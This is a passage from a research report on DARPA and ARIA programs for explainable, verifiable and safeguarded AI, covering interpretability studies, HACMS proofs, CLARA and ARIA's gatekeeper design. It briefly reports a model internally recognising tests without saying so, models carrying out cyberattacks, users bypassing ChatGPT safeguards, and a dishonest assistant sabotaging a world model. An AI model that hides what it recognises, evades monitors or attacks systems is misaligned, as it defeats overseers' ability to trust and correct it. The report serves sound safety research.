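Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task may have produced some of these results. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. Their point weakens the criticism of particular methods, but it hardly helps a user decide whether to believe a map. RISE, the program's own method, is less exposed to that criticism because it uses only the network's outputs, so its maps have to change when the outputs do.

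The test has stayed in use longer than the maps. Researchers now apply it to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a language model's activity into separate features. In 2025 they found that the usual summary scores often do not show whether a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Many early studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed that the AI in those studies was usually more accurate than the people. If a person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, anything that makes the person accept every recommendation will raise their accuracy to 90 per cent, even an uninformative explanation.

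They therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. More than 1,500 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law questions. Some participants saw only its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a reason written by a human expert.

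People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's stated confidence did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the program's finding that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong.

Part of the answer may be how much work it takes to check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of the AI's answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. Highlighting a word in a beer review doesn't save the same effort, because the reader still has to read the review. On this view, designers would test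 whether a person can check the answer faster with the explanation than without it, and many of the explanations that researchers have studied would fail.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to the practice of explaining opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. For example, a simple rule that matches the decisions of a lender's neural network for 900 of 1,000 applicants is wrong about its decisions for the other 100.

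Rudin reproduced DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability and called it fictional. Her best-known counterexample concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Florida, an algorithm from Rudin's group found a list of three rules that was about as accurate, and that a defendant can read and dispute. The list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no such arrest for everyone else.

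Defenders of post hoc explanation have two decent answers. First, as Zachary Lipton had pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a model's readability depends on its size as well as its type, so a rule list with thousands of entries is no easier to follow than a small neural network. Second, Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, whereas nobody has a list of rules that can summarise a contract. For images, her own group proposed networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training examples. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

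Neither answer helps much when a court uses an opaque score and three simple rules would be enough. Rudin's criticism was also awkward for DARPA, which had funded little work on readable models. But it was of little use to the companies building language models, because their products do things that no readable model can.

### Interpretability in late 2026

By the early 2020s most company researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons. Some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and one famous example responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

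Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread it. He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Better tools, newer model designs and different definitions each account for some of the difference. Cammarata says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as "one thing", and he calls the audits behind it preliminary.

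His colleagues offered firmer evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the strongest 8 per cent or so of the active neurons in one model and found that its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. That would leave far less for a person to read. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that, in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, while the number needed, which is what anyone following a model's reasoning has to deal with, rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) added that outsiders cannot tell whether such results carry over to the companies' unpublished designs, though some of them probably do.

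Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron activates for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. This fits poorly with the idea that a fact is stored in one place, although most of the neurons involved were related to the fact.

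Anthropic switched units off to see what the network got wrong, as Bau did in his 2020 work on ski resorts. Anthropic did not necessarily get the idea from him, since neuroscientists and engineers had long studied systems by disabling parts of them. But its use of the method means that an approach DARPA helped to fund is more promising than it seemed three years ago.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons picked out by a Claude agent or a simple automated search generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They were more helpful to auditors looking for behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

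The tool closest to the program's original ambition came from elsewhere at Anthropic. DARPA had suggested in 2016 that a second network could learn to explain the first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The reconstruction step adds a check that the woodpecker sentences lacked, because a description that merely sounds right will not contain enough information to rebuild the activity. The check is partial because the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team confirmed important findings by other means. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal that the model's internal activity sometimes represented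 a situation as a test when its output did not mention this.

Lindsey prioritizes this sort of work for practical reasons. The gap between models' internal reasoning and what they write down is growing, and Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that turn internal activity into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

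### The program's place on the influence ladder

The Explainable AI program clearly reached rung 2, use by other researchers. People with no connection to the program still use ROME to edit models, and Bau's work, which moved from units in image networks to language models, gave the field methods that researchers still debate. That is a better result than the fate of the toolkit suggests, and a fair return on about $73 million.

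The evidence for influence at rung 3 is weak. Anthropic's monitors are the kind of safeguard that rung describes, but the company developed them with its own methods and money. DARPA is connected to them through a scientist whose early work it helped fund and whose lab later trained one of Anthropic's researchers. There is no evidence of influence at rung 4, since the leading models of late 2026 are still end-to-end networks and their developers are still working out how to read them after training.

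## What have DARPA's programs for provable and logic-based AI achieved?

Explainable AI never settled how to measure a good explanation. An earlier DARPA program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), had a goal that was much easier to test. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017 and dealt with vehicle software rather than AI, and ARIA later took it as a model. Its researchers tried to write software that hackers could not take over, and to prove mathematically that whole classes of attack would fail. DARPA has since looked for similar guarantees for systems that learn, which has been much harder. The agency issued the call for its most ambitious attempt, CLARA, only in February 2026.

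### Proving that an attack cannot work

In 2011 security researchers took over a car with a music CD. The song played perfectly on a PC, but the file contained extra data that overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player and let the researchers run their own code. DARPA aimed HACMS at flaws of this kind, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017).

A buffer is a stretch of memory with a fixed size. Suppose a program has a 16-slot buffer for a message and an attacker sends 20 characters. If the program doesn't check the length, it writes the last four into the neighbouring memory, where they may change what the program does next. A tester can try messages of 5, 16 and 20 characters but can't try every possible message, while a proof covers them all. If the slots run from 0 to 15 and the program rejects any message longer than 16 characters, then an accepted message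 of n characters fills slots 0 to n − 1, and n − 1 is never more than 15.

Arguing separately for every buffer in a helicopter's software that the code stays within its own memory would be tedious. The software company Galois therefore designed Ivory, a programming language that produces only code with this property. Engineers who wrote in Ivory got the guarantee without having to think about it.

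DARPA also had two finished products to build on, which were crucial to its decision to fund the program. One was CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a proof that its translations are faithful. The other was seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which controls which parts of the machine every other program can access).

### What the hired attackers could and could not do

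DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the vehicles and all their documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft. They could also have taken over Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry two pilots, and crashed it or sent it anywhere, as seL4's developers recall in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

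The program's engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new software

- never reads or writes memory it should not;
- drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials;
- eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The last guarantee covers only messages that arrive, because an attacker can still jam the radio. The quadcopter's rewritten software also lacked a few features of the original, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation. The red team had another six weeks to attack it but could not break in.

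For the next round, DARPA made the test harder and more realistic, since it is rarely practical to rewrite all the software in a vehicle. The engineers left the camera running on an ordinary, unverified Linux system, and DARPA gave the red team full control of that system to see whether the attackers could break out of it. The seL4 kernel separated it from the rest of the vehicle's software. The kernel's developers had proved that no component can ever gain more access than the written policy gives it, or alter data that the policy does not let it alter. The attackers destroyed the camera software, as expected, but could not affect the flight.

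In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a course in Arizona, with people on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter stayed on course. DARPA later let hackers at DEF CON attack the quadcopter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they could get into the video camera but could not reach the controls from there.

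This is unusually good evidence. The proofs cover every possible message but depend on assumptions, and the red team tested those assumptions with full knowledge of the design. DARPA also had a baseline measurement to compare the results with, which its Explainable AI program lacked.

Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, and few of them were experts in proof. They proceeded in four steps:

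1. Run the old mission software, unchanged, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This adds no security but makes the next step possible.
2. Split the software into several virtual machines, with only narrow channels between them.
3. Rewrite the critical parts, such as the link to the ground station, so that they no longer need Linux. Leave the camera where it is.
4. Work out what the whole system guarantees, given what each part guarantees and what the kernel keeps apart.

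Fisher and her colleagues compare this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. A company can add strong guarantees to an existing system, provided it is willing to take the system apart.

### What nobody proved, and what the proofs cost

Nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure, so DARPA is generous in describing the result as code with machine-checkable proofs "that the code was safe and secure". The seL4 team proved theorems about the kernel and its setup, but argued only informally from those to the safety of the aircraft. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Ivory prevents certain crashes but not wrong calculations. A hijacked camera could still send false pictures to the mission software, which has to check them.

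CompCert shows how an assumption can fail. In 2011 a team led by John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in various compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had yet verified and in its description of the hardware. About six years of computer time turned up no bugs in CompCert's verified core, although every other compiler had bugs in the corresponding part.

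Proofs are also long. Fisher and her colleagues collected figures for several verified programs:

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 227 processor cycles per basic message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| RockSalt sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 | Faster than Google's unverified checker |
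| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | Not given | Same as the standard version |

The kernel needed 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Its team took two person-years to design and write it, eleven to prove it correct, and another nine to improve the proof tools. Nearly all of that work came before HACMS, so others had already done the most labor-intensive part of the foundation DARPA built on.

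The program itself may have cost a little more than the $80 million Fisher remembers. DARPA put $23.9 million into it in fiscal 2014 and $24.0 million in 2015, and asked for $34.5 million for 2016. If Congress granted the request, the total for those three years alone was $82.4 million.

The seL4 developers say that companies can now build highly assured systems on their kernel for less than the cost of traditional testing. The developers have an interest in this claim, and it leaves out the years already spent on the kernel, but it is plausible for systems like the helicopter. When the kernel keeps the parts separate, engineers only have to verify a few of them. The developers acknowledge that the saving shrinks if safety depends on many large components working correctly.

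### Slow adoption, even with a willing customer

HACMS had a customer in the armed forces, which own helicopters, fear hackers and can require proofs in their contracts. Safety research on leading AI models has no such customer. Fisher and her colleagues hoped that the armed forces would require proofs, and that contractors would then use their new skills on civilian products such as pacemakers.

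DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The Army has tried formal methods on a light off-road vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* traces the Army's interest in these methods to HACMS. In a keynote talk, Fisher (2025) showed at least eight other DARPA programs in the same field, including ones on reading files safely and repairing old code.

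But ordinary use is still some way off. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), the Air Force will use the agency's formal-methods tools on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, in one of several trials that DARPA and the armed services are funding together. The trials, which come eight years after the helicopter's flight, last about two years each and are meant to show how much time, money and expertise the tools require. The tools are attractive because testing a typical software upgrade for an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months.

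### Why the method does not carry over to neural networks

Fisher and her colleagues advise engineers not to verify existing code. Writing a program and its proof together is much easier, because the programmer can choose designs that are easy to prove things about. A trained neural network is close to the worst case for verification, because it comes from training rather than from a programmer who had a proof in mind.

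A proof also needs a precise specification of what to prove. Experts can write the long specification for a microkernel, but nobody can define, in terms of pixels, exactly what makes a photograph show a truck, which is why engineers train networks to recognise trucks.

One response is to contain the network as HACMS contained the camera. By the end of the program, the Little Bird had a verified "geofence", a small monitor that overrides the rest of the software if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. This kind of monitor would work equally well if a neural network were choosing the route. But it can only prevent harms that people can describe exactly, and a border on a map is much easier to describe than bad medical advice.

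DARPA has also paid for several attempts to change what engineers require of the learning system or how they build it. Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (2013–2017) supported languages in which a person writes down how the data might have arisen, and the software works backwards from the data to estimate the unknown values. For example, a user might write that a thermometer shows the true temperature plus a small random error, and the software would estimate the temperature from the readings. The model is readable because a person wrote it. The DARPA program helped fund research languages such as Anglican, developed at Oxford, and Venture, developed at MIT.

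Assured Autonomy, which ran alongside Explainable AI, covered vehicles with learned components. One of its test cases was a Boeing research network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. DARPA announced AI Quantified (AIQ) in 2024 to develop mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. Its results would add to what people know about a model without requiring a different design.

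DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program went further toward a new design by seeking neuro-symbolic systems. DARPA chose four teams for the three-phase program, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects*. The awards were fairly small. SRI received $5.4 million, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, and a UCLA group received $2.8 million over three years, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024).

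ANSR also promised less than HACMS. Its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*. Most work that people want from AI fits that description, but without an exact specification, there is nothing exact to prove. ANSR therefore counts a system as trustworthy if it withstands disturbances and attacks, behaves predictably relative to some specification, and is supported by varied evidence. This standard is closer to aircraft certification than to a mathematical proof about a kernel.

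### CLARA's plan to put rules inside the learning

Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) has a more radical aim. Its manager, Benjamin Grosof, wants to "turn the industry paradigm inside-out" by putting automated reasoning "throughout the guts" of machine learning. In a paper of the same name, Grosof (2026) told applicants that people could not yet extend the assurance of logical rules widely to machine learning. So DARPA did not consider the problem solved, either by ANSR or by other work.

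Grosof's case for rules rests partly on a pilot project that he and others described in 2015. They turned a US banking regulation into logical rules, so that software could check a transaction and show the proof behind each answer. Someone who disagreed with an answer could find the exact line responsible and edit it. Compared with checking by hand, the software was roughly 1,000 times faster and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. But lawyers had already written the regulation as rules, and nobody has done that for most of the knowledge in a language model.

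DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) distinguishes integrated reasoning from tacked-on reasoning. In a tacked-on design, a learned model usually sends requests to a separate reasoning system. In the integrated design DARPA wants, the model uses logic both to learn and to answer.

In some cases the distinction matters less than DARPA suggests. If a language model writes a mathematical proof and a separate program checks it, the reasoning is tacked on, but the proof is as good as any other. Ammann's certificates at ARIA rely on this arrangement. DARPA's objection is stronger when there is no finished output, such as a proof, to check. One of Grosof's examples is a weapon system that must not fire at a target too close to a school bus. A separate rule-checker can enforce the distance only if the neural network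 has detected the bus.

### Learning to read digits from their sum

Grosof's example of what CLARA might build on is DeepProbLog, a system that trains neural networks and logical rules together. In its best-known demonstration, the system gets pairs of pictures of handwritten digits, labeled only with the sum of the two digits, and a rule that the sum is the first digit plus the second.

Take a pair whose sum is 7. A neural network looks at each picture and assigns probabilities to the possible digits:

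| | Network's guesses |
|---|---|
| Left picture | 3 (probability 0.6) or 5 (0.4) |
| Right picture | 4 (probability 0.8) or 2 (0.2) |

The system uses the rule to find every way of making 7 from these guesses. The digits could be 3 and 4, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or 5 and 2, with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The system therefore gives the correct sum a probability of 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, and the loss is −ln 0.56, or about 0.58.

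Training then works as it does for a language model, except that the derivatives are calculated through the rule as well as the network. Raising the left picture's probability of "3" slightly raises the probability of 7 by 0.8 times as much, because a 3 needs a 4 beside it to make 7. Raising the probability of "5" by the same amount raises the probability of 7 by only 0.2 times that amount. The probabilities of "3" and "5" have to add up to 1, so training pushes "3" up and "5" down. If "3" rises to 0.65, the probability of 7 becomes 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59. After thousands of pairs, the network has learned to read the digits without anyone having labelled them.

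The rule supplies knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn from many more examples, and it remains readable afterwards. An engineer who wants differences instead of sums can change the rule and keep the network.

However, the network that reads the digits is as opaque as any other, and a misread digit makes the sum wrong, just as a misread payslip leads to a wrong loan decision. People also wrote the addition rule by hand. DARPA told CLARA's applicants not to assume that anyone would supply the rules, so a team may have to learn them from data, which is much harder.

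Another difficulty is that the number of combinations the software may have to consider grows rapidly with the number of pictures. With ten possible digits per picture, it rises from at most 100 for two pictures to up to ten billion for ten.

### How structure keeps the calculation small

Grosof illustrates the problem with 600 statements, each true or false. They might describe a military supply chain: "the depot is short of fuel", "the convoy is late", and so on. To reason about them with complete generality, a system needs a probability for every combination of true and false. That makes 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, a number with more than 180 digits, and no computer could store them.

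Now suppose the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and statements in different groups do not affect one another. Each group needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, so the whole system needs 60 × 1,024 = 61,440. An ordinary laptop could find the probability of any overall combination in well under a second by looking up one entry in each table and multiplying the results.

This only works if the groups are independent of each other. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the depot runs short of fuel and a 10 per cent chance that the convoy is late. If the two are independent, both happen 1 per cent of the time, but if a fuel shortage is what makes the convoy late, both happen 10 per cent of the time. In the second case, a system that put them in different groups would underestimate the risk tenfold, even though its arithmetic was correct and its proof valid.

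An applicant raised a related objection. In practice, nobody knows the structure beforehand, so a system has to learn it, which might be as hard as solving the original problem. DARPA replied that it expects this to be one of the program's technical challenges, but does not accept that having to learn the structure must make the problem as hard as before. That is a reasonable position for a research funder, but it is unproven.

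Grosof also suggests letting the software decline to answer. With a technique called restraint, a system can give a statement the value "undefined" instead of working out every consequence. He has published on Ergo, one of the rule systems that offer restraint, so he knows the approach well and is presumably inclined to favour it. It is a sensible option for safety if the people relying on the system have a plan for when it does not answer.

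### How DARPA will score the teams

CLARA has two phases, of 15 and nine months, and six measures of success.

| Measure | First phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, with errors no higher than the state of the art | Same |
| Reliability on the combined task, including unusual cases | Better than the state of the art | Same |
| Kinds of AI tightly combined | At least two, including one of learning and one of reasoning | At least three, including two of learning |
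| Computing time | Polynomial when answering | Polynomial when answering and when training |
| Training data for a new task | No target | Less than the state of the art |
| Shared software library | Works with every team's tools in the evaluators' tests | Same |

To be fully verifiable, a system has to support its outputs with automatic proofs and present its reasoning in layers, with each step expanding into at most about ten others. Polynomial time means that the running time grows like a fixed power of the amount of knowledge in the system, so doubling the knowledge might make the calculation four or eight times longer. If the time grew exponentially, adding a single statement could double it. A polynomial limit rules out exponential growth, but the method can still be slow. A cubic method with a million facts could need 10¹⁸ steps.

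These targets improve on those of Explainable AI, which called for high performance but set no figure. CLARA's teams must build systems that match the best existing ones and prove their answers. If they succeed on difficult tasks, they will have shown that the trade-off between accuracy and readability does not hold for those tasks.

It matters a great deal who decides what counts as the state of the art. According to Grosof, each team and the program's independent evaluators decide this together. Applicants first propose their own tasks, benchmarks and data, and the evaluators then check the systems against them.

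A team therefore has a strong incentive to choose a task that suits rules. Suppose it picks a logistics problem on which the best published system has an error rate of 12 per cent. A provable system with an error rate of 11 per cent would pass, even if a leading language model, untested on that problem, would have had an error rate of only 5 per cent. The evaluators may object that the baseline is weak, but they would have to find a better one.

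An applicant also asked DARPA whether teams might tailor their methods to the evaluators' test scenarios. The agency replied that most of its measures relate to tasks the teams propose themselves. This makes the teams' methods hard to compare. The teams will all face the same problem only at two hackathons, for which the evaluators will write common scenarios after the teams have chosen their own tasks. The hackathons count for part of one measure out of six, and the winner of each gets about $30,000, or 1.5 per cent of the most a team can receive. The Explainable AI program ended up without a ranking of its methods because its teams used different tests, and the same may well happen with CLARA.

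The program also seems to leave out testing explanations on people, which Explainable AI did well. DARPA does not expect the teams to need ethical approval for research on human subjects, which suggests that it will judge explanations mainly by their logical form. A proof in tidy steps is easier to follow than a list of weights, but a logistics officer might still miss an error in it. Explainable AI's experiments on questions like this often had disappointing results.

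Probabilities also make "verifiable" harder to interpret. One applicant pointed out that guarantees about a probabilistic system hold only if the learned part gives accurate probabilities, and asked how likely a terrorist threat would have to be before a school bus could fall within a target area. DARPA answered that systems should report how uncertain their probabilities are, for example with upper and lower bounds. That information would help a commander, but neither it nor any proof could determine what risk is acceptable.

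### Small awards and no results yet

Each CLARA team can receive at most $2 million over two years, an amount a team in Explainable AI could get in a single year. CLARA's teams also have to pay for their own computing, and DARPA will not give them a large model to start from. The program's scope includes language models, as one type of neural network, but nobody can train a leading one on this budget.

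CLARA therefore can't replace the industry's design by itself, despite its slogan. At best, a few teams will show that deeply integrated systems work on modest problems, and will publish software that others can try to scale up. Grosof seems to accept this, since he classes the work as exploratory and lists building a commercial community and setting standards as possible next steps. The software has to be open source, which should help. But a company would still have to believe that a method proven on a small logistics problem will keep its advantages in a model many thousands of times larger, and pay to test it at that scale.

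DARPA planned to make the awards by 16 June 2026 and start work on 22 June. It did not say in advance how many teams it would fund, and it does not appear to have announced the winners or any early results. If the program began on time, the first phase will end around September 2027 and the second in June 2028.

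## How was ARIA's Safeguarded AI meant to make powerful AI safe?

When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, it assumed that the most capable models would stay opaque and that engineers would have to build guarantees around them, whereas CLARA's teams are trying to build logic into the learning. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024). Ammann, his successor, puts the program's funding at £59 million. ARIA has since changed course, but the original plan was unusually explicit about what a guarantee would require.

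Dalrymple started from the gaps in testing, which widen when users connect a model to software that calls it repeatedly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers. The paper calls for developers of the most dangerous systems to show that those systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to.

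### The three parts of the gate

ARIA's safeguard, which it called a gatekeeper, would let an AI system act only if the system came with a safety guarantee that somebody had checked. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a world model, a specification and a verifier to establish that guarantee.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, engineers can prove things only about the AI's inputs and outputs, for instance that a power-grid controller never orders a generator to exceed its rated power. To prove that hospitals won't lose electricity, they need equations for the network, demand and likely faults.

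The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. In Dalrymple's example, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose engineers simulate a million days on the grid, running each day twice with the same weather and faults, once with the AI in charge and once with it idle. People are harmed on 300 of the days with the AI in charge, but on 240 of those days the same people are also harmed when it is idle. That leaves 60 days in a million, or 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit. A proof would put an upper bound on this figure, which a simulation can only estimate. Under this limit, a day on which the AI harms one person counts the same as a day on which it harms a million, so guarding against disasters would require another limit.

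The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification within the world model. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
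| Specification | Human judges follow their intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | A complete account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that also examine the system's internal states | A proof short enough for a person to read |

They count only the top three of their eleven verifier levels as strong guarantees. A developer could also mix levels within one system, using a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. The overall guarantee would then be no stronger than the looser model allows.

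### From a frontier model to a working controller

A developer would start with several copies of a leading AI model and train each for a different job. For a power grid, the work would go roughly like this:

1. *Describe the grid.* AI assistants read scientific papers and measurements, question experts and propose additions to the world model. People review every change, as programmers review each other's code.
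2. *Agree on the limits.* Representatives of the people affected decide which risks they will accept, and AI assistants help them express those decisions as numbers.
3. *Train the controller.* A different copy learns to run the grid. Engineers may shrink or simplify it to make proofs about it easier.
4. *Search for a proof.* Another copy looks for a certificate that the controller stays within the limits from every starting condition in the model. If it finds a case where the controller fails, engineers add that case to the training data and return to step 3.
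5. *Check the proof.* A small program, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate. The controller goes into service only if the program accepts it.
6. *Keep watching.* Software compares live data with the world model and switches to a simpler backup controller if the two diverge.

Nobody has to trust the controller or the system that found the proof, so Dalrymple was willing to let both be far more capable than any person. He limited the assistants in steps 1 and 2 to roughly human ability and made people responsible for auditing their work. This was sensible because a dishonest assistant could do the most damage in those steps. If it left out one way that a fault spreads between substations, the power could still go out even if every later proof was correct.

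The gate can also check individual actions rather than the whole controller. Dalrymple cites one such arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture, in which engineers first build a simple backup controller that can return the grid to a safe state. Before each action by the AI, software tries to prove that the backup could still make the grid safe afterwards. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Engineers therefore don't have to prove anything about the AI's neural network, however large it is.

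### Who was to build it

Dalrymple divided the program into three technical areas and gave each of them a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Technical area | Sceptical claim | What the teams were to supply |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally define safety in the real world | A common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to store, edit and check them |
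| TA2, Machine learning | A provably safe AI system could not compete | AI that helps write models, searches for proofs and trains controllers that pass |
| TA3, Applications | Businesses would use ordinary AI anyway | Working systems in a few industries |

TA1 was the most mathematical part. Engineers describe power lines with differential equations, breakdowns with probabilities and epidemics with other tools. Dalrymple wanted one language that could combine them, so that a model of a lockdown could feed into a model of electricity demand. He thought early AI researchers had made the mistake of writing down a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world, and he did not want anyone to repeat it.

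ARIA planned to publish TA1's software as open source but keep most of TA2's work secret, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also make it follow a malicious one. Dalrymple therefore wanted a single institution, preferably in Britain, with excellent security and a board whose only mission was to ensure that AI's benefits to society substantially exceeded its risks. TA2 also included research on how groups could agree on acceptable risks and decide whether to deploy a system.

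For TA3, he looked for problems that scientists already understood well, where a lack of trust was limiting the use of AI and an existing method provided a baseline. Grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials were candidates. After early feedback, ARIA moved the first small TA3 grants ahead of most of the technical work, so that users' needs could shape the tools.

By the end of the program, at least one system was supposed to beat current practice in both performance and robustness, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. This was a better target than Explainable AI or CLARA had, because a grid operator's existing software is a baseline that the team being tested did not choose.

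### Getting everyone behind the gate

Dalrymple wanted to influence far more than power grids. ARIA's later *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* described the original aim as a consensus that powerful AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks".

The thinking was that companies and governments race to build powerful AI partly because each fears that a rival will build it first. They might agree to hold back if researchers could show them a safe alternative with large enough benefits. Under Dalrymple's conditions, gated AI had to be able to reduce the danger from rogue AI systems to an acceptable level within 15 years, and in the meantime earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could.

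He illustrated the argument with a game between two players, who each choose safe or mainstream AI. A player scores 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, and 0 if there is an accident. On his assumptions, the expected scores are:

| Your choice | Your score if the rival is safe | Your score if the rival is mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

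Each side does better by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Either outcome can therefore last once both sides expect it, and a successful program was supposed to make it credible that both would hold back.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous mainstream AI is. Dalrymple assumed a 50 per cent chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with the safe design. He chose 50 per cent as the least confident assumption, not as an estimate. With his other numbers unchanged, the incentive to hold back disappears once the risk drops below about 34 per cent. At 20 per cent, a player facing a safe rival would score about 0.79 by racing and 0.66 by holding back. Both players would race, although both would be better off if neither did. A successful demonstration on a power grid would therefore not persuade a government to hold back if it thought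 the risk was 20 per cent.

A gate around an existing model is on rung 3 of the influence ladder. The plan would have reached rung 4 only if developers had begun training their leading models to be easy to verify.

### A certificate, step by step

Suppose an AI controller manages a hospital's reserve of charged batteries. In the world model, the reserve rises by 1 each hour with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4. Harm means the reserve reaches 0. The hospital starts with 12 batteries and will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of ever running out.
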